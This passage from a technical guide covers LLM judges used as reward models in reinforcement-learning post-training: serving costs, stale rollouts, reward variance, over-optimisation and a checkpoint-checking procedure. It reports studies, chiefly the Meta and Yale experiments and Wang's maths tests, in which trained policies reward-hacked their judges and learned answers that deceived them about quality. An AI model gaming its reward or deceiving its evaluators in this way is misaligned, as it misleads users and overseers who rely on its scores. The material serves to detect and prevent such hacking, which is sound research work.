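In large runs, the judge usually has its own server. Nvidia's NeMo Gym software separates the programs that conduct rollouts, the servers that run language models and the servers that compute rewards. The training loop sends an answer to a reward server and gets a number back, so a developer can replace a unit test with a judge, or add copies of the judge, without rewriting the loop. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs. Having each copy vote eight times increased the calls eightfold but lengthened the anchor run by only 11%, which suggests that the judges had spare capacity.

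The judge can start before the whole batch is finished. Rollouts vary greatly in length, so many are ready long before the slowest one. When the last of a prompt's 16 rollouts finishes, pointwise scoring has one call left to run, a ring has two, eight anchors have eight and all pairs have 15. If the server can run these calls at the same time, the delay is about the length of one judgement for all four methods.

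A developer can also do some of the work before training. CE-RM's criteria depend only on the prompt, and anchors come from a fixed model, so neither requires the policy's responses. Generating the anchors for *RRC* took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

Prefix caching reduces the number of tokens the judge must read, because the server reuses its stored results when two requests begin with the same text. With a 500-token prompt and sixteen 1,000-token answers, comparing all pairs in one order means reading 300,000 tokens. Processing the prompt once, and each answer that appears first once, reduces this to 135,500. Reading accounts for only a third of the judge's time in the worked step, so the judge's total time falls by about a fifth. The instructions and the prompt need to come before the answers, because any difference near the beginning prevents reuse.

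Mixing fast and slow tasks in a batch wastes time because the whole batch waits for the slowest reward. Yang and colleagues therefore trained on one domain at a time, or grouped domains with similar answer lengths and checking times. In their coding stage, a separate server took 427 seconds to run 2,048 programs on 384 processor cores. For software repairs that they couldn't run, they used gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and the share of bugs fixed on a standard test rose from 41.9% to 44.3%.

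### Training on slightly old answers

*RM-R1* proposes writing the next batch during judging, and the time this saves depends on the comparison pattern. Suppose writing takes 120 seconds, updating takes 60, and eight additional H100s run the judge from the worked step.

| Pattern | Judging | Step time, waiting for the judge | Step time, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 60 s | 240 s | 180 s |
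| All pairs | 450 s | 630 s | 450 s |

When responses are compared in a ring, judging adds no time to the run if it overlaps with the other work. Judging is the slowest step when all pairs are compared, even with overlapping, so only more judge chips or fewer comparisons would make the run faster.

The drawback is that the policy writes each batch before it has learned from the previous one. The judgements remain valid, because the answers haven't changed, but the updated policy might no longer write those answers. Training software can correct for this by weighting each token:

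weight = probability under the current policy ÷ probability when the token was written

A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. Very large weights make training unstable, so developers limit them. Whitehouse and colleagues capped the weights at 2, and Yang and colleagues ignored tokens with weights outside the range 0.5 to 2 during distillation. Both groups were correcting for small differences between the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them, but the same method works for old answers.

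In both Nemotron projects, Nvidia avoided training on old answers by making one update per batch and then generating new rollouts. Yang and colleagues chose this for stability and accuracy. In a run of 30 steps, waiting 450 seconds per step for the judge would add less than four hours, so a developer planning a short run may not need to overlap judging with other work.

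## Checking that the trained model has really improved

Training almost always raises the reward, because the optimiser adjusts the policy to do so. A higher reward is therefore weak evidence that users would prefer the new answers. Researchers at Meta and Yale trained policies that earned rising scores from both the judge used in training and a much larger model, but found that some of the policies had learned to produce answers that misled both. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the reward model, and collecting it costs little compared with the training.

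### Benchmark scores and results in use

Developers usually choose a reward model by how often it picks the better of several labelled answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In the PPO experiments described earlier, Malik and colleagues got similar policies from reward models with very different scores on RewardBench 2. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks, which predicted best-of-N results well but training results poorly.

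Even for best-of-N, a reward model's benchmark score can fail to predict results. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites rank correlations between RewardBench scores and best-of-N results that range from −0.4 to 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Malik and colleagues' much higher figure of 0.87 came from 113 reward models of widely varying quality, which are easier to rank than a few good ones. In the survey's own comparison of six process reward models, one with only moderate accuracy at finding errors came first in four of six practical tests.

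The gap arises partly because a benchmark's answers usually come from other language models, while in training the reward model scores only the policy's answers, which change with every update. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whether or not a policy can exploit them. Suppose two reward models are each right 90% of the time, but one makes scattered mistakes that largely cancel out over thousands of updates, while the other overrates any confident-sounding answer, so every update makes the policy sound more confident.

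### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A reward model can also rank answers correctly but give them nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through the reward variance, which they compute over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

reward variance = average of (reward − mean reward)²

One reward model might score four answers, from worst to best, as 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2, which ranks them perfectly. Another might score them as 2, 5, 4 and 9, which gets one of the six pairs wrong. Some training algorithms compare each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others. With these algorithms, the best answer gets an advantage of 0.2 from the first model and 5.3 from the second, so the second model pushes the policy towards it about 27 times as hard.

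Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to an eighth, the bound doubles, however accurate the reward model is.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with an existing reward model standing in for people's true preferences. They trained several reward models on different mixes of answers from the policy and a public dataset, and put all the rewards on a common scale. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave compressed scores.

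| Source of rewards | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True preferences | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

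The perfect ranker improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from only seven sources of rewards, one of which was designed to demonstrate the effect.

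A reward model with high variance can make training look more successful than it is. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one spread its scores for different answers most widely. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in the true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on which policy the researchers trained.

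GRPO's division by the standard deviation should reduce this problem, but it amplifies noise by the same factor. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfect ranker is always the best choice. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts training results.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

If a judge writes out its reasoning, a developer can also check whether the reasons make sense. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the example of a judge comparing a sympathetic answer and a clinical answer to a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but only because that answer uses bullet points, so a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points.

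The researchers compared two judges with almost the same accuracy, the general-purpose Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the reasons given for each correct verdict matched a reference explanation.

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, in pairs | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
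| Correct verdicts, Reward Reasoning Model | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Share of these with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Share of these with unsound reasons, Reward Reasoning Model | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Rewards rose steadily when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each judge. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the one trained with the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed. The two judges differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that unsound reasons caused the collapse.

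Training a judge only on whether its verdict is right can make its reasons worse. For Qwen3-14B, this training raised the share of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, the share fell to 29.2%, and policies trained with these judges improved more. Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and graded the reasons, so the measure may favour judges that reason like Gemini.

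### Over-optimisation

A policy can improve at first and then get worse while its reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised policies against them. The policies' scores from the large model rose and later fell, while their scores from the smaller models kept rising.

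They measured how far a policy had moved from the original by the KL divergence, the average of

log (probability of an answer under the new policy ÷ its probability under the original)

With d as the square root of this divergence, the true gain followed two simple curves:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and beyond that point extra samples make the chosen answer worse. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Choosing among only 16 answers already gives a gain of 0.99.

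Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Adding a penalty on KL divergence acted like stopping training early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but at any given distance it was no better than one trained without the penalty.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the gain can't exceed

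σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in true quality, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit, and the policy risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. A law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. These experiments tested best-of-N and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers, so the limit is a rough guide for reinforcement learning.

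### How Meta and Yale tested reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to test whether reasoning makes judges better for training other models. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length about each answer and gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scored answers.

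Judges without reasoning, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained by reinforcement learning with

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gpt-oss-120b's score)² ÷ 81

An error of three points therefore still received a reward of 0.89, while output without a valid score received −1. This second stage mainly fixed formatting, cutting the share of judgements that ran on without stopping or had other faults from 5–10% to under 1%.

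The researchers then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters by GRPO. They used each judge's expected score as the reward because it is finer than a whole-number score. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

### Close agreement, different policies

The researchers measured agreement between the small judges and gpt-oss-120b with Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column below shows how gpt-oss-120b scored the policies trained with each judge.

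| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, 43 tokens on average | 79.9 | Worse hacking than with 200 tokens |
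| 8B, imitated reasoning, 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning, 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

How closely a judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b was a poor guide to how well training with that judge would work. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed most closely, but the policies trained with it ended up reward hacking. The scores of policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge kept rising, even though that judge agreed less closely.

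Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking that judge. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the score they got from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b score peaked higher and fell later. The researchers also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented the hacking.

Reasoning alone wasn't enough. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, also failed. An ordinary Qwen3 4B model, used as a reasoning judge with no extra training, improved the policies only slightly. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason led to milder reward hacking than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the policies trained against it still got worse in the end.

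### What the judging cost

Each policy trained on four machines with eight A100 chips each, and the reasoning judge ran on another four. A run of up to 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 chip-hours, half of which went to the judge. Training a reasoning judge took roughly another 800 to 1,500 chip-hours, not counting the compute gpt-oss-120b used to produce the labels.

The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with judges that compared every pair of rollouts. The results followed the same pattern, with reward hacking under the non-reasoning judge and rising scores under the reasoning judge. Pairwise training took about six times as long on the same chips. At that rate, 1,200 steps would need about 46,000 chip-hours, and the researchers didn't attempt larger pairwise experiments.

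The reasoning judges didn't necessarily use more arithmetic. For a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes 982 tokens needs about 4.0 × 10¹³ FLOPs, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that only reads needs 4.2 × 10¹³. But the larger judge takes less chip time, about 170 seconds for the 2,048 answers in the worked step, compared with about 310 for the smaller one.

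### Policies that learned to deceive judges

When the researchers read the answers behind the rising scores, they found that the policies had learned to write answers that misled the judge about their quality, and had not become more helpful. One policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, did this consistently in more than 100 answers the researchers checked by hand. The scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, probably when the policies learned this strategy.

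The judge's instructions already warned against answers written to manipulate the score. The researchers strengthened the warnings several times, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the deceptive answers high scores.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1 was the judge for Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark that uses different prompts from training and compares answers in pairs. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, just above the far larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. The policy trained with pairwise judging scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The other two policies didn't do as well on this benchmark, so the deception doesn't always transfer.

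The study shows that a judge trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning can withstand some kinds of hacking that defeat a larger judge that doesn't reason. It doesn't show that longer reasoning led to better answers, because the answers were scored by gpt-oss-120b, which the policies had learned to fool. The small judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may share its weaknesses. It was an imperfect reference from the start, since Lai and colleagues found that 38% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unsound reasons.

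The study also did not compare methods at equal total compute. A developer could have used the judge's 3,840 chip-hours for a larger scalar model, fresh labels during training or more rollouts. None of the training studies covered here tests reasoning judges against such alternatives with a fixed budget. This study also included no human ratings to show whether an earlier checkpoint was a real improvement.

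### A test with known answers

The nearest independent test uses mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The judge saw each solution but no reference answer, and the policy's reward came from the probabilities the judge gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. The table shows the larger policy's results on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps.

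| Source of rewards | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answer known | 61% → 65% | – |

When judges provided the rewards, the policy became more convincing but no more accurate. In a larger test on 500 problems, rewards based on the correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the policy could learn from this training method. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with rewards based on the correct answers, so its failure to improve with judges is less informative.

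Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but size did not reliably predict this across families. When Wang trained the smaller policy with 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges from three families, the judges' rates of accepting wrong answers rose by 37% to 85% of the gap between the starting rate and 100%. None of the judges wrote out its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't replicate the main comparison by Meta and Yale.

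Accuracy on randomly sampled answers can overstate how much training has improved a policy. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when its answers were sampled randomly. When it always wrote the most probable next token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the policy's samples more like its usual answer, rather than improving that answer. Developers should therefore test a policy with the same sampling settings that its users will get.

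### A checking procedure

These results suggest a procedure that a small team can follow:

1. **Choose a held-out judge before training.** It should come from a different model family from the training judge and from any model that labelled the training judge's data. The developer should never use it for rewards.
2. **Set aside prompts for every domain.** About 200 per domain is a reasonable start, with answer keys, unit tests or format checks wherever possible.
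3. **Test the reward model on the policy's own answers.** Eight answers to each of 100 prompts will show whether it often gives them nearly equal scores. People or programs can label some of the pairs to measure its accuracy.
4. **Score saved checkpoints.** Both judges should assess the same new answers. The held-out judge compares them with the starting policy's answers, in both orders.
5. **Have people read samples.** Readers should see the old and new answers in random order, without any scores.
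6. **Stop when the results diverge.** If the training judge's score keeps rising over two checks while the held-out judge, the readers or the tests show no gain, the developer should go back to the last good checkpoint.

The first checks should come early because, in Wang's experiments, the weakest judges were accepting many more wrong answers after 13 or 14 training steps, though this may take longer with larger policies or lower learning rates. Checking every 10 steps for the first 50 steps and every 50 steps after that would catch most such failures.

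Here is a made-up run with 800 prompts for the held-out judge and 100 for the readers:

| Step | Training judge's score | Held-out judge prefers new answer | Readers prefer new answer | Maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 58% | 57% | 63% |
| 200 | 7.4 | 63% | 61% | 64% |
| 300 | 8.1 | 62% | 55% | 64% |
| 400 | 8.8 | 71% | 38% | 60% |

At step 300, only the training judge's score is still rising. The readers' figure has fallen, but its standard error is about 5 points, so the fall could be chance, and the developer should have them read more pairs. By step 400, the held-out judge's score has risen too, but the readers clearly prefer the old answers. The best choice is step 200, but a developer relying on the two judges would release the worst policy in the table.

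A sudden jump in both judges' scores, as in the Meta and Yale runs, is a reason to read more answers before training continues. Readers should check some random answers and some with the highest rewards, where successful deception is most likely to appear. If 5% of answers have a flaw that readers can recognise, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed answer.

Readers can also check the judge. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people labelled 120 cases that four language-model judges had decided, using the judges' instructions but without seeing their verdicts. The people confirmed 91% of the cases the judges flagged, and the judges caught 86% of the cases the people flagged. Agreement was only 80% for the two judges that looked for reward hacking in answers, so a judge's report that a policy isn't hacking needs checking too.

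The developer should look at each domain separately, because an average can hide a serious loss. If chat, code and safety each improve by 3 points and factual accuracy falls by 9, the average doesn't change. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, warns that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any domain. It also found that a reward model's low-end scores may predict the results of training better than its average score does.

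Picking the checkpoint that a held-out judge scores highest also selects for that judge's mistakes, though far more weakly than training does. The final comparison should therefore use new prompts and human readers.

At the illustrative prices used earlier, running the judge on 800 comparisons in both orders costs about $5 per checkpoint. Reading 100 pairs takes a person about five hours at three minutes each. A small team could run the judge at every checkpoint and have people read pairs at every third one, or whenever the scores jump.

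The developer also needs a second run, with a scalar reward model and the same total budget, to find out whether an expensive judge was worth the money. The money saved on judging can go towards more rollouts or fresh labels. If readers like both policies equally, the next run doesn't need the judge.
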